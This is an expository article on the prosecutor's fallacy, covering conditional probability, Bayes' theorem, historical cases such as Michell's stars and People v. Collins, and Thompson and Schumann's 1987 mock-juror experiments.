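# The prosecutor's fallacy: its origin and formal statement

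## The two probabilities and the theorem that connects them

A person commits the prosecutor's fallacy by treating the probability of finding a piece of evidence if the defendant is innocent as the probability that the defendant is innocent if that evidence is found. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave the error its name after hearing it from a prosecutor, though expert witnesses and judges make it too.

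In an American robbery trial, investigators had a partial DNA sample from a bandana in the robbers' vehicle, and an expert testified that only one person in 4,100 would match it as strongly as the defendant, Johnson, did. According to *Lies, damn lies, and statistics*, a post on the legal blog 600 Camp, the prosecutor told the jury in closing of "the 1 in 4,100 chance that it's not him." The expert's evidence supports a different statement, that if the DNA is not Johnson's, there is a 1 in 4,100 chance that he would match this well. The prosecutor took this probability of a match, which assumes the DNA is someone else's, and presented it as the probability that the DNA is someone else's, given the match.

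### The terms

A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of A on the assumption that B is true. It equals the probability that A and B are both true, divided by the probability that B is true:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is not zero.

The order of the letters matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000. Some 16.6 million Americans were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of them died, out of about 2.4 million deaths at all ages. The probability that a person died, given that they were 75 or older, is therefore 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. The probability that a person was 75 or older, given that they died, is 1.36/2.4, or 0.57. The results differ because the same 1.36 million people are divided by different totals.

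In a trial, let H be the hypothesis that the defendant is guilty, not-H its denial, and E the evidence. P(H) is the prior probability of guilt and P(H|E) the posterior probability. "Prior" means only that the calculation has not yet taken E into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) points out that the word wrongly suggests an order in time, since a prior may rest on testimony that the jury heard after E.

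Thompson and Schumann distinguished two kinds of statistic that affect these probabilities. Suppose Joan works in a tall building and owns a briefcase, and someone wants to know whether she is a lawyer. The percentage of women in the building who are lawyers is a base rate, the frequency of the outcome in question. The percentage who own briefcases is an incidence rate, the frequency of a trait that is only evidence for the outcome. In court, the incidence rate is typically the share of people with a certain blood type or DNA profile. The base rate would be the share of guilty people in some comparison population, which hardly anyone knows.

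Base rates can outweigh very good evidence. *Fundamentals of Probability and Statistical Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, a Royal Statistical Society guide for lawyers and expert witnesses by Aitken, Roberts and Jackson, gives the extreme case, in which nobody in a region has a disease. Every positive test there is wrong, even if the test errs only once in a million.

The last term is the likelihood ratio, P(E|H) divided by P(E|not-H). It measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Both probabilities are needed to assess the evidence. *Legal Probabilism* retells an example in which a prosecutor in a child abuse case offers evidence that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the likelihood ratio is one and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

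The ratio is often simple for a forensic match. A guilty suspect is certain to match, so P(E|H) = 1. An innocent suspect is no more likely to match than anyone else, so P(E|not-H) is the incidence rate. Thompson and Schumann adopt both assumptions, and add that the culprit's identity must be the only issue in dispute. If the defendant admits being there and pleads self-defence, the incidence rate of his blood type has no bearing on his guilt.

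### Bayes' theorem

The definition of conditional probability allows two ways of writing the probability that H and E are both true. Setting them equal, and then dividing by P(E), gives the theorem that bears the name of the British clergyman Thomas Bayes:

P(H|E) × P(E) = P(H and E) = P(E|H) × P(H)

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E) here is the overall probability of the evidence, whoever is guilty. It has two parts, one for each way the evidence could arise:

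P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not-H) × P(not-H)

Many people find the theorem easier to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, so that odds of 1 to 10 correspond to a probability of 1/11. Write the theorem once for H and once for not-H, divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

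In words, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

Aitken and colleagues describe the theorem as "a logical and legitimate procedure for transposing the conditional". It is therefore valid to derive P(H|E) from P(E|H), and the fallacy is doing so without the multiplication the theorem requires.

### How large the error is

The general form of the error is the transposed conditional, which substitutes P(E|H) for P(H|E). By the theorem, P(H|E) equals P(E|H) multiplied by P(H)/P(E). The two conditionals are therefore equal only if P(H) = P(E), or if H and E cannot occur together, in which case both are zero. In the mortality figures, P(H)/P(E) is 2.4/16.6, or about 0.14, so anyone who read the 57% as the death rate of the elderly would overstate that rate by a factor of about seven.

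Courts usually hear the version about innocence. The theorem holds for not-H just as it does for H:

P(not-H|E) = P(E|not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

The prosecutor's fallacy amounts to dropping the final fraction. This gives the correct result only if P(not-H), the probability of innocence before the match, equals P(E), the overall probability of a match. Nothing about a trial makes them equal. If the defendant starts out as probably innocent and the trait is rare, P(not-H) is close to one and P(E) is close to zero, so the fallacious figure makes innocence look far less likely than it is.

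Krämer and Gigerenzer (2005), in *How to Confuse with Statistics*, recall an absurd instance from letters in *Nature*. The argument was that a randomly chosen human has about a 1 in 6 billion chance of being the Pope, John Paul II is the Pope, and therefore John Paul II is almost certainly not human. In a population made up entirely of humans, the missing fraction, P(human)/P(Pope), is 6 billion. Multiplying P(Pope | human) by this fraction gives P(human | Pope) = 1.

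Prosecutors tend to add a second step, subtracting the false probability of innocence from one. In Wuppertal, Germany, in 1973, a workman was accused of murdering another workman's wife. Krämer and Gigerenzer report that a forensic expert correctly put the probability of a chance match between the blood groups at 0.027, but then gave the probability of guilt as 97.3%. Evidence from textile fibres raised that figure to nearly 100%, and only a perfect alibi saved the man. The expert's mistake was to treat 0.027 as the probability of innocence. Subtracting it from one was valid, since the probabilities of guilt and innocence must add up to one.

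### Ten thousand and one suspects

An example from Aitken and colleagues makes this easier to see by using whole numbers. A crime has 10,001 possible culprits. One of them is guilty and certain to match the DNA from the scene. The profile occurs in 1 person in 1,000, so about 10 of the 10,000 innocent people also match. The police arrest one of the 10,001 and find that he matches, but they have no other evidence against him.

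| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| No match | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |

P(match|innocent) is the number of innocent people who match divided by the total in the innocent column, which is 10/10,000, or 0.001. P(innocent|match) is the same ten people divided by the total in the match row, which is 10/11, or about 0.91. The fallacy is to treat 0.001 as the probability of innocence, which makes the probability of guilt 0.999. The actual probability of guilt is 1/11, or about 0.09, too low to meet even the civil standard of proof, which is lower than the criminal one.

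The formula gives the same result. P(innocent)/P(match) is 10,000/11, or about 909, and 909 times 0.001 is 0.91. In terms of odds, the suspect's odds of guilt start at 1 to 10,000, and the likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10. The ten innocent matches are an expected number, and the actual number could be seven or fourteen. The odds calculation uses the rate of 1 in 1,000, so it doesn't depend on the exact count.

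Suppose the match probability is still 1 in 1,000, but other evidence, such as an eyewitness and stolen property in the suspect's flat, has already brought the probability of his guilt to one half. Among 20,000 such suspects, 10,000 would be guilty and 10,000 innocent. All the guilty ones would match, and so would about 10 of the innocent. The innocent would therefore make up 10/10,010, or about 0.001, of those who match. A juror who transposed the conditional would get almost exactly the right answer, but only because the prior probability of guilt happened to be one half.

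In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) argues that the fallacy consists in reading an expert's likelihood ratio as the posterior odds, which amounts to assuming prior odds of one. This differs very slightly from transposing the conditional. For a trait found in 1 in 1,000 people, reading the likelihood ratio as posterior odds gives odds of guilt of 1,000 to 1. Transposing gives 999 to 1, which would be exactly right only if the prior probability of guilt were 0.49975. The difference has no practical importance for rare traits, and both errors can fairly be described as assuming an even chance of guilt beforehand.

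With the trait still at 1 in 1,000, the probability of innocence depends on the prior as follows:

| Prior probability of guilt | Probability of innocence after the match | Fallacious figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,001 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the fallacy favours the defendant by making innocence seem about nine times as probable as it is. So a defendant's guilt doesn't show that the reasoning at his trial was sound. According to the Open University, a DNA expert in the English rape case R v Deen treated a match probability of 1 in 3 million as the probability that the DNA came from someone else, and the judge repeated the mistake to the jury. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but a second jury, which did not hear the error, convicted Deen again.

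### The missing prior

The fallacy leaves out the prior, which Bayes' theorem requires but does not supply. Two jurors can accept the same likelihood ratio, apply the theorem correctly and still disagree about guilt because they started from different priors.

Sometimes even calculating the likelihood ratio requires a guess. Cuellar describes a real murder case, with details altered, in which the victim's jacket lacked a zipper pull tab and the police found a consistent one in the defendant's backyard a year later. The manufacturer had made 5 million such zippers for the state. Nobody knew how many other tabs there were, so Cuellar supposes 500 million. That gives a likelihood ratio of 101 that the tab came from the jacket, prior odds of 1 to 505 million, and posterior odds of about 1 to 5 million. The guess doesn't affect the posterior odds here, though Cuellar worries that it might, because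 a larger guess raises the likelihood ratio and lowers the prior odds in the same proportion. The choice of prior matters far more. It treats the tab in the backyard as a random draw from every tab in the state, and any other evidence tying the defendant to the victim would make it much too low.

Who should supply the prior is partly a legal question. In the United Kingdom, according to the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Probabilities for propositions*, expert witnesses generally testify only about the probability of the evidence and leave the probability of the disputed facts to the judge or jury. Cuellar recommends the same division for experts who report likelihood ratios. A probability of innocence depends on a prior, so experts who commit the fallacy overstep their role as well as miscalculate.

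Frequentist statisticians also object to using a prior at all. They reserve probability for things that can happen repeatedly, so they regard it as nonsense to give a hypothesis a probability. Krämer and Gigerenzer note that this view is the more common one in forensic science. Most writers who apply probability to trials reply that P(H) is a degree of belief based on evidence. The expert in Wuppertal was wrong on either view, because frequentists would not assign any probability to guilt, and those who treat probability as a degree of belief would have reached a different figure from his.

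When people can't agree on a prior, it may be enough to try a range of them. *Legal Probabilism* does this for State v. Boyd, a 1983 Minnesota paternity case in which the chance that an unrelated man would match was 1 in 1,121. A prior of 0.01 that the defendant was the father gives a posterior of about 0.92, and any prior above roughly 0.008 gives at least 0.9. The mother's testimony alone would give most people a prior well above that, so the court didn't need an exact figure. The threshold is almost the same, about 0.009, for the 1 in 1,000 match among 10,001 suspects, but there a suspect with no other evidence against him has a prior of about 0.0001.

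## How the error was recognised before it was named

### Michell's stars

Astronomers and mathematicians encountered the problem of the missing prior in the mid-nineteenth century, in a dispute about stars that look close together in the sky. Such stars may be neighbours, or one may lie far behind another on nearly the same line of sight. In 1767, the English clergyman John Michell had tried to decide between these explanations by calculating how improbable the close groups would be if the stars "had been scattered by mere chance".

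In *An Inquiry into the Probable Parallax, and Magnitude of the Fixed Stars*, Michell calculated the probability that a randomly placed star falls within one degree of another by dividing the area of a circle of that radius by the area of the whole sky, which gave 1 in 13,131. For the Pleiades, a cluster with six stars easily visible to the naked eye, he supposed that the sky held about 1,500 stars at least as bright as the faintest of the six. He took one of them, Maia, as the centre. For each of the other five, he calculated the chance that some star out of 1,500 would lie at least that close to Maia. The chances ran from 0.004 for the nearest to 0.07 for the farthest, and he multiplied all five to get about 1 in 745 million. Any of the 1,500 stars could have been the centre of such a group, and allowing for this brought the figure to 1 in 496,000. In his main text he rounded the odds against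 such a group to "near 500000 to 1".

Michell's calculation has flaws. Hughes and Cartwright (2007), in *John Michell, the Pleiades, and Odds of 496,000 to 1*, point out that six stars form fifteen pairs, of which Michell used only five, and that the sky has about 720 stars of the required brightness. Their modern calculation gives 1 in 2.1 billion, so Michell greatly overestimated how likely chance was to place the stars so close together.

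All these figures are probabilities that the stars would be grouped this way if they were scattered by chance. After extending the argument to fainter clusters, Michell concluded that the stars really do gather in systems, "the odds against the contrary opinion being many million millions to one". He had calculated the odds against the grouping, but here he stated odds against the assumption of chance itself. He did not say how probable that assumption was beforehand, or how often gravity would produce such groups.

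He was right about the Pleiades, which gravity does hold together. He was also right about the double star β Capricorni, which belongs to a system with eight known members, but his evidence was much weaker than he thought. He put the odds against a chance pairing at 80 to 1, assuming that only 230 stars in the sky were as bright as these two. Hughes and Cartwright count about 5,570 as bright as the fainter one, which raises the probability of a chance pairing to 21%.

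### Boole's two unknowns

The Scottish physicist James Forbes attacked Michell's inference in the *Philosophical Magazine*, in a letter dated July 1849 and a paper of December 1850. He denied that the improbability of close groups of stars under random scattering showed that the stars were physically connected. Part of the dispute was over what "random" means. According to *George Boole*, an online guide to the mathematician's work on probability, the letter prompted Boole to publish two papers in the same journal in 1851, the first explicitly on Michell's problem.

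Boole (1854) returned to Michell's problem in *The Laws of Thought* and distinguished two probabilities. Michell had calculated how improbable a pair like β Capricorni would be if the stars were scattered at random. Boole wrote that the problem requires the probability of a physical connection "when such a combination has been observed". He also described the mistaken inference that, because the result was very improbable under the hypothesis, the hypothesis itself was about as improbable.

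He then put the problem in general terms. Let x be a hypothesis, such as random scatter, and y a phenomenon that might occur if x is true. Let p be the probability of y on the assumption of x, which is what Michell calculated, and P the probability of x once someone has observed y. Boole showed that

P = ap / [ap + c(1 − a)]

where a is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation and c is the probability that y would occur if the hypothesis were false. This is Bayes' theorem in other letters, with x in the position that innocence occupies in a trial. Boole called a and c "arbitrary constants", because nothing in the problem fixes their values. A small p generally makes P small too, he wrote, but not if a is large or c is small.

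Some invented values show how much this matters. Let p be Michell's 1 in 496,000. Suppose an astronomer starts out 99% sure that the stars lie at random, and thinks that even a physical law would produce a group as tight as the Pleiades in only one sky in a thousand, so that c is 0.001. Then P is about 0.17, more than 80,000 times as large as p. Nobody in Boole's time could say what c was for the stars. It is rarely such a problem with a forensic match, where c is the probability that a guilty suspect matches and is close to one.

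Boole mainly criticised a calculation about planets by the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan. De Morgan had found a probability of 0.00000012 that the planets' orbits would lie so nearly in one plane if every inclination were equally probable. He concluded that the odds in favour of a "necessary cause" were 1 to 0.00000012. Boole showed that his own formula gives this result if c, the probability of the arrangement given a cause, is one and a, the prior probability of a cause, is one half. De Morgan had stated the first assumption but not the second. The same even prior makes the prosecutor's fallacy give almost the right answer for a rare trait.

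Boole did not think that anyone was entitled to choose these values. He wrote that the experience needed to fix them was beyond human reach, and he referred readers to Forbes's paper. He also rejected the usual solution of treating all possibilities as equally probable when nothing is known about them, because the result depends on which possibilities are treated this way. His example was an urn with infinitely many balls, each black or white. If every proportion of white balls is equally probable, then after nine white draws the probability of a tenth is 10/11. If instead every possible colouring of the individual balls is equally probable, the probability is 1/2, the same as before any draws.

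Barry Gower defended Michell in a 1982 article on the dispute. He argued that Michell's reasoning has some force that doesn't depend on questionable Bayesian principles, and that ambiguities in the notion of randomness leave Forbes's objections inconclusive. A modest version of Michell's argument seems to survive Boole's analysis. If gravity makes close groups much more probable than random scatter does, then finding many of them favours gravity, whatever the value of a. This argument compares c with p and needs no prior, but without a prior it can't yield odds of many million millions to one against the rival opinion.

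### People v. Collins

In June 1964, someone in Los Angeles pushed over a woman who was walking home and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description, but the victim couldn't identify Janet and the neighbour's identification of Malcolm was shaky. *People v. Collins* (Sullivan, 1968), the opinion of the Supreme Court of California, describes how the prosecutor tried to make up for the weak identification evidence with arithmetic.

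The prosecutor called a college mathematics instructor, who explained that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor supplied the probabilities himself: 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde woman, 1 in 10 for a bearded black man and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million, and he invited the jury to infer that this was the chance that the defendants were innocent. He added that his figures were conservative, and that "the chances of anyone else besides these defendants being there" were really "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and in 1968 the court reversed his conviction.

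Part of the problem was the 1 in 12 million figure itself. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six probabilities, and no proof that the traits were independent. Tribe (1971) illustrates the lack of independence in *Trial by Mathematics* (*Harvard Law Review*). If one man in ten is black and bearded, and most such men also have moustaches, then nearly one man in ten has all three features, whereas the prosecutor's method gives one in forty. Correcting this alone would change 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3 million. The factor for an interracial couple also overlaps with the others.

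Perfect data would have fixed those defects, but the inference about innocence would still have been wrong. Even if the arithmetic was right, the court wrote, "one still could not conclude that the Collinses were probably the guilty couple". The figure measured how rarely a random couple would fit the witnesses' description of the robbers, assuming that description was correct. The jury needed to know which of the few couples who fit it had committed the robbery.

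In an appendix, the court calculated the chance that more than one couple fitted the description. If 12 million couples might have been in the area, each with a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting, the probability that none fits is about 0.37. The probability that exactly one fits is about the same, which leaves about 0.26 for two or more. The witnesses had seen one such couple, so the court excluded the possibility of none, divided 0.26 by 0.63, the probability of at least one, and gave the result as approximately 41%.

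The 41% depends heavily on the number of couples, which the court admitted nobody could determine. The same formula gives 23% with 6 million couples and 69% with 24 million. The 41% is also not the probability that the Collinses were innocent, because they could have been guilty even if a second couple fitted the description. Calculating that probability requires a prior probability of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 1 in 6 million, which makes the probability of guilt about 0.7 and of innocence about 0.3. If there were 24 million equally suspect couples, one of them guilty, about two innocent couples would also fit, and the probability of innocence would be about two in three. Tribe counts the guilty couple as one of the two, and so gets about one in two. On any of these assumptions, the prosecutor's figure was wrong by a factor of millions.

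The lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley objected to the court's appendix. They argued that if 1 in 12 million is a fair estimate of how common such couples are, it already implies how many there are, and a population of 12 million should contain one. Tribe replied that this would be true of a frequency measured in a known population. The prosecutor had multiplied guesses about a much larger population, so the number of matching couples among the suspects could easily differ from the expected number.

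### A theorem for the jury

Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, credit the Collins case with "kick-start[ing] modern interest" in how courts interpret probabilities. In 1970, Finkelstein and Fairley proposed that an expert show jurors how to use Bayes' theorem to combine a match with the rest of the evidence.

In their example, someone has stabbed a woman to death, and her boyfriend had quarrelled violently with her the night before. A palm print on the knife resembles his, and such prints occur in one person in a thousand. Each juror would first estimate from the other evidence the probability that the boyfriend had used the knife. The expert would then show that, for a print this rare, a prior of 0.01 becomes 0.909, a prior of 0.25 becomes 0.997 and a prior of 0.75 becomes 0.9996. For a print found in one person in ten, the prior of 0.25 would rise only to 0.769. Finkelstein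 and Fairley expected many jurors to be surprised at how strong the case became. In their informal survey, most people would have reached a higher probability of guilt with the theorem than without it.

Tribe agreed with them that one in a thousand was not the probability of innocence, but he objected to the remedy. He argued that most jurors have no practice in putting numbers on their suspicions, so one might write down 0.33 and another 0.43 for the same state of mind, and the theorem would turn these guesses into misleadingly exact results.

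Tribe was more troubled by Finkelstein and Fairley's assumptions that a guilty man would certainly leave a matching print and that an innocent man's print would match only by coincidence. A murderer may wear gloves, or may plant a knife that an innocent defendant has handled. Tribe supposed a one in ten chance that a guilty man would leave no recognisable print and a one in ten chance that someone had framed an innocent one. A prior probability of guilt of 0.25 then rises to 0.75 instead of 0.997. Jurors have no evidence from which to estimate such chances, and he feared that they would forget them once an expert had presented the figure of 0.997. This is a serious objection to using the incidence rate for P(E|not-H), though Tribe used Bayes' theorem itself to work out how much the omitted possibilities mattered.

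Evidence can also enter the calculation twice. The police may have suspected a man because of his palm print, and a juror who knows this may already have allowed for the print in the prior. Even separate items can interact. In Tribe's example, a fifteen-minute robbery took place between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning, and witnesses saw the accused half a mile away at 3:10 and again at 3:20. Either sighting alone makes his involvement more likely by placing him near the scene, but together they clear him, because they leave no gap of fifteen minutes. Bayes' theorem can handle this, but only if the juror judges each new item in light of all the earlier ones, and Tribe thought this would make the method incomprehensible to anyone without mathematical training.

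Tribe had other objections that would apply even if the numbers were accurate. Asking jurors for a probability of guilt before they have heard the defence conflicts with the presumption of innocence, which he understood as a commitment to treat the accused as innocent rather than an estimate that he is. He did not think that an artificially low prior would solve this. If the other evidence justifies a prior of one half, a new item with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises it to 0.999. With the same item, a juror who pretended that the police had picked the defendant at random from 200 million Americans would reach only 1 in 200,000. Tribe also objected to a jury announcing that it was 95% sure and convicting anyway, because it would be openly accepting a one in twenty risk of punishing an innocent person. He saw a moral difference between convicting innocent people by mistake, as juries do,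 and deciding in advance how many such mistakes to allow.

In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe opposed the formal use of probability by jurors, but not its use in studying evidence. He repeatedly used Bayes' theorem himself to expose errors in other people's reasoning. *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, a later reply, objects that he would ban from legal fact-finding the kinds of analysis that scientists, engineers and planners routinely use.

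Part of the disagreement was about how jurors behave. Tribe feared jurors would give statistics too much weight, while Finkelstein and Fairley thought jurors would give them too little. In 1987, Thompson and Schumann cited the two articles as opposing positions and noted that no one had directly studied how people evaluate incidence rates.

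## Thompson and Schumann's 1987 paper

### Two lawyers' mistakes

Both names come from conversations with lawyers. An experienced deputy district attorney insisted to one of the researchers that subtracting the incidence rate of a matching trait from one gives the probability of guilt. He argued that if the defendant and the culprit share a blood type that 10% of people have, an innocent defendant would have a 10% chance of matching, so this defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann called this the prosecutor's fallacy. They first heard the opposite mistake from a criminal defence attorney, who dismissed matches because many other people would also match. On this view, matching a blood type that 1% of people have is no evidence of guilt in a city of a million, since about 10,000 residents share it.

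The term was in use before the 1987 paper appeared. In the doctoral dissertation *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence*, Goodman (1986) tested mock jurors for the prosecutor's fallacy and compared the results with those Thompson had reported in 1984 and 1985.

Thompson and Schumann explained the prosecutor's mistake with an example from outside the courtroom. Suppose that all lawyers own a briefcase, that one person in ten in the general population owns one, and that a certain man has one. By the prosecutor's method, he is 90% likely to be a lawyer. But lawyers are rare, so most briefcase owners are probably not lawyers. If one person in 200 is a lawyer, for instance, 1,000 people include 100 briefcase owners, five of whom are lawyers, and the probability that the man is a lawyer is 5%.

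In symbols (Thompson and Schumann write D for E), the prosecutor's fallacy is

P(H|E) = 1 − P(E|not-H)

This is another way of writing P(not-H|E) = P(E|not-H). In the paper's worked case, someone thinks a suspect 20% likely to be guilty and then learns that he shares the culprit's blood type, which has an incidence rate of 10%. Bayes' theorem gives

P(H|E) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.71

The prosecutor would answer 0.90. The footnote with the calculation misprints the prior as 0.25, which would give 0.77.

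The defense attorney's fallacy leaves the probability of guilt where it was:

P(H|E) = P(H)

For anyone not already certain of guilt or innocence, a match is irrelevant only if the likelihood ratio is one. When a guilty suspect is sure to match, the ratio is 1/r, where r is the trait's incidence rate, so it equals one only if everybody has the trait. A match on a blood type found in 1% of people multiplies the odds of guilt by 100.

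Judges have made this mistake too. In People v. Robinson (1970), New York's highest court found that a match on type A blood had no probative value because about 40% of the population has it. Such a match is weak evidence, but it still multiplies the odds by 2.5, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.71. Thompson (1989) recounts in *Are Juries Competent to Evaluate Statistical Evidence?* that the court disavowed the ruling in 1985 and accepted that a match on a common trait can matter a great deal alongside other evidence.

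### When the prosecutor's answer is nearly right

Thompson and Schumann noted two situations in which the prosecutor's method gives roughly the right answer. One is a prior near 0.50, as in the earlier example of a trait found in 1 person in 1,000. The exact prior needed depends on the incidence rate. If a guilty suspect is certain to match, the posterior odds are the prior odds divided by r. The prosecutor's answer, 1 − r, corresponds to odds of (1 − r)/r. The two are equal when the prior odds are 1 − r, which means a prior probability of

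P(H) = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

This is 0.474 for a trait that 10% of people have and 0.495 for one that 2% have, and it approaches one half as the trait becomes rarer.

The other situation is a very low incidence rate, below about 1%. Thompson and Schumann wrote that the correct and the fallacious probabilities of guilt then both approach 1 and may be indistinguishable in practice. This is true only if the prior probability of guilt is much larger than the rate. If both are one in a million, the probability of guilt after the match is about 0.5, while the prosecutor would put it at 0.999999. For a rare trait, the probability of guilt reaches 99% only when the prior odds are at least 99 times the rate. In the example with 10,001 suspects, the rate was only 0.1%, yet the matching suspect was probably innocent because the prior odds were far below that threshold.

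Thompson and Schumann's remark fits the kind of case they studied, in which the police already suspect someone for other reasons. A prior of 0.10 and a rate of one in a million give a probability of guilt above 0.99999. The remark becomes dangerous when the match is the only reason for suspecting the defendant, because the prior may then be as small as the rate.

### A hair in a ski mask

In their first experiment, Thompson and Schumann gave 144 undergraduates a written account of a liquor store robbery by a man in a ski mask. The police caught a suspect nearby who fitted the clerk's description of the robber's height, weight and clothing. He had neither the mask nor the money, but both were in a rubbish bin near where they caught him. The students estimated the probability that he "really did it". They then read that his hair was indistinguishable under a microscope from a hair inside the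 mask, and estimated the probability again.

Half of them read that there was only a 2% chance of the defendant's hair matching if he were innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, which would be about 20,000 people in a city of a million. The information about the match was the same, but the answers differed:

| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, about 20,000 in the city" |
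|---|---|---|
| Answered exactly 0.98 (prosecutor's fallacy) | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 3 of 72 (4.2%) |
| Did not change their estimate (defense attorney's fallacy) | 6 of 72 (8.3%) | 12 of 72 (16.7%) |
| Neither | 50 of 72 | 57 of 72 |
| Mean final estimate of guilt | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The wording clearly affected how often participants committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Its effect on the defense attorney's fallacy was small enough that chance could explain it in a sample of this size.

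Most students made neither error but still raised their estimates too little. Their average estimate rose from 0.25 to 0.63. When Thompson and Schumann applied Bayes' theorem to each student's first estimate, the average came to 0.93.

The researchers inferred the students' reasoning from their numerical answers, so they could have missed some cases of the prosecutor's fallacy and wrongly counted others. A student who committed the fallacy but took off a few points for possible laboratory error might have written 0.95 and been counted as committing neither fallacy. A student who started at 0.50 and applied Bayes' theorem correctly would have reached 0.98 and been counted as committing the prosecutor's fallacy. Interviews afterwards give some reassurance that the 0.98 answers were classified correctly. Some of these students thought that a 98% chance of guilt followed directly from the 2%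 rate. Others argued that if 2% of people would match, there was only a 2% chance that someone else was the robber. An unchanged estimate is harder to interpret, since it could also come from a student who didn't trust hair comparison.

### One man in two thousand

Real jurors also hear lawyers argue about what a match means. In the second experiment, 73 undergraduates read about a murder in which the victim had wounded the killer with a knife. The killer left blood of a type found in one person in 100. A detective noticed a neighbour wearing a bandage and put the probability of his guilt at 0.10. The neighbour then turned out to have the killer's blood type, and the students said how far the detective should revise his estimate. Giving students the initial estimate addressed a weakness of the hair experiment, in which students might have seemed too cautious only because their own initial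 estimates had avoided very low numbers.

Every student read two fallacious arguments, with half the students reading them in the opposite order. The prosecution argument was that only 1% of people have this blood type, so there is only a 1% chance that someone else committed the crime and a 99% chance that the suspect did. The defence argument was that about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 have this blood type, so the suspect has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being guilty and the match has little relevance.

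The figure of 1 in 2,000 would be correct if there were no other evidence and all 200,000 residents were equally likely to be the killer. The match would then raise the probability that the suspect is the killer from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 2,000. That is a hundredfold increase, so the match is powerful evidence even on the defence's own assumptions, and the probability stays low only because it started so low.

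In the experiment, the detective had already put the probability of guilt at 0.10 based on other evidence. Unlike almost all of the 2,000 people with the killer's blood type, this man was a suspect. Multiplying his prior odds of 1 to 9 by 100 gives odds of 100 to 9, or a probability of 0.92. Replacing the detective's 0.10 with 1 in 2,000 would absurdly make the suspect look less guilty because he shared the killer's rare blood type.

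The students nevertheless found the defence argument much more convincing. Fifty of them (68.5%) called it correct, 21 (28.8%) called the prosecution argument correct, and only 16 saw that both were wrong. Each student gave a revised estimate after each argument. Of these 146 estimates, only four (3%) were exactly 0.99, while 82 (56%) were the same as the detective's estimate. Even among the 37 students who had so far read only the prosecution argument, 18 gave the match no weight. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students may have sensed something wrong with the argument and disregarded the evidence as well.

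These results also show that the exact-number method can miss many people who accept the fallacy. Twenty-one students endorsed the prosecutor's reasoning, but only three ever gave the prosecutor's number, so at least 18 accepted the fallacy as an argument without applying it in full.

The average revised estimate was 0.28, far below 0.92. Even students who raised the detective's estimate averaged only 0.43. The arguments had some influence. After reading only one argument, students who had seen the prosecution's averaged 0.42 and those who had seen the defence's averaged 0.18.

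Thompson and Schumann concluded that people more often give a match too little weight than too much. They still thought the prosecutor's fallacy was the main danger in admitting incidence rates, because jurors who ignore a statistic are no more likely to go wrong than jurors who never hear it. They suggested that courts could stop experts from stating the rate as the probability that the defendant would match if innocent, and require them to give a percentage and the number of local people who would match. Defence lawyers might also "fight fallacy with fallacy", though both approaches would lead more jurors to disregard the match.

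The claim that an ignored statistic does no harm seems true only if jurors would otherwise hear nothing about the match. But a court can admit the match and exclude only the numbers, as the Minnesota Supreme Court did in State v. Boyd. A juror who would have given such a match some weight might give it none after hearing that 20,000 other people share the trait.

### How common the fallacies are

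Goodman found no evidence that jurors are prone to the prosecutor's fallacy. In one study, psychology students read about a murder in Boise, Idaho, and a matching blood type shared by 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the city's 100,000 people. Only 3 of 182 students (1.6%) gave the exact complement of the rate as the probability of guilt. This conflicts less with the 1987 results than it seems to. Goodman's students read a percentage and knew the size of the population, and similar wording in the hair experiment had led only 4.2% of participants to commit the fallacy.

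In the other study, Goodman gave 223 jurors at a courthouse a case of suspected arson in which petrol samples matched and the chance of a random match was 1 in 1,000. When asked how strongly the match indicated arson, 8% answered 99% or more. The share answering 99% or more rose to 15% when jurors were asked how likely it was that someone had started the fire deliberately. Goodman did not count the 15% as evidence of the fallacy, because those jurors could also have been considering the owner's debts and recently increased insurance. Goodman suspected that Thompson had found higher rates of the fallacy in earlier studies because Thompson had not separated these two questions.

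Like Thompson and Schumann, Goodman found that people underused the evidence. Students who read that one person in 1,000 had the blood type put the probability of guilt at 47% on average. A comparison group that was not told of a match averaged 29%. Starting from that figure, Bayes' theorem would give a probability of more than 99% after the match. About a third of the students could not work out how many people in Boise had the blood type, and nearly three quarters failed to convert the percentage into odds.

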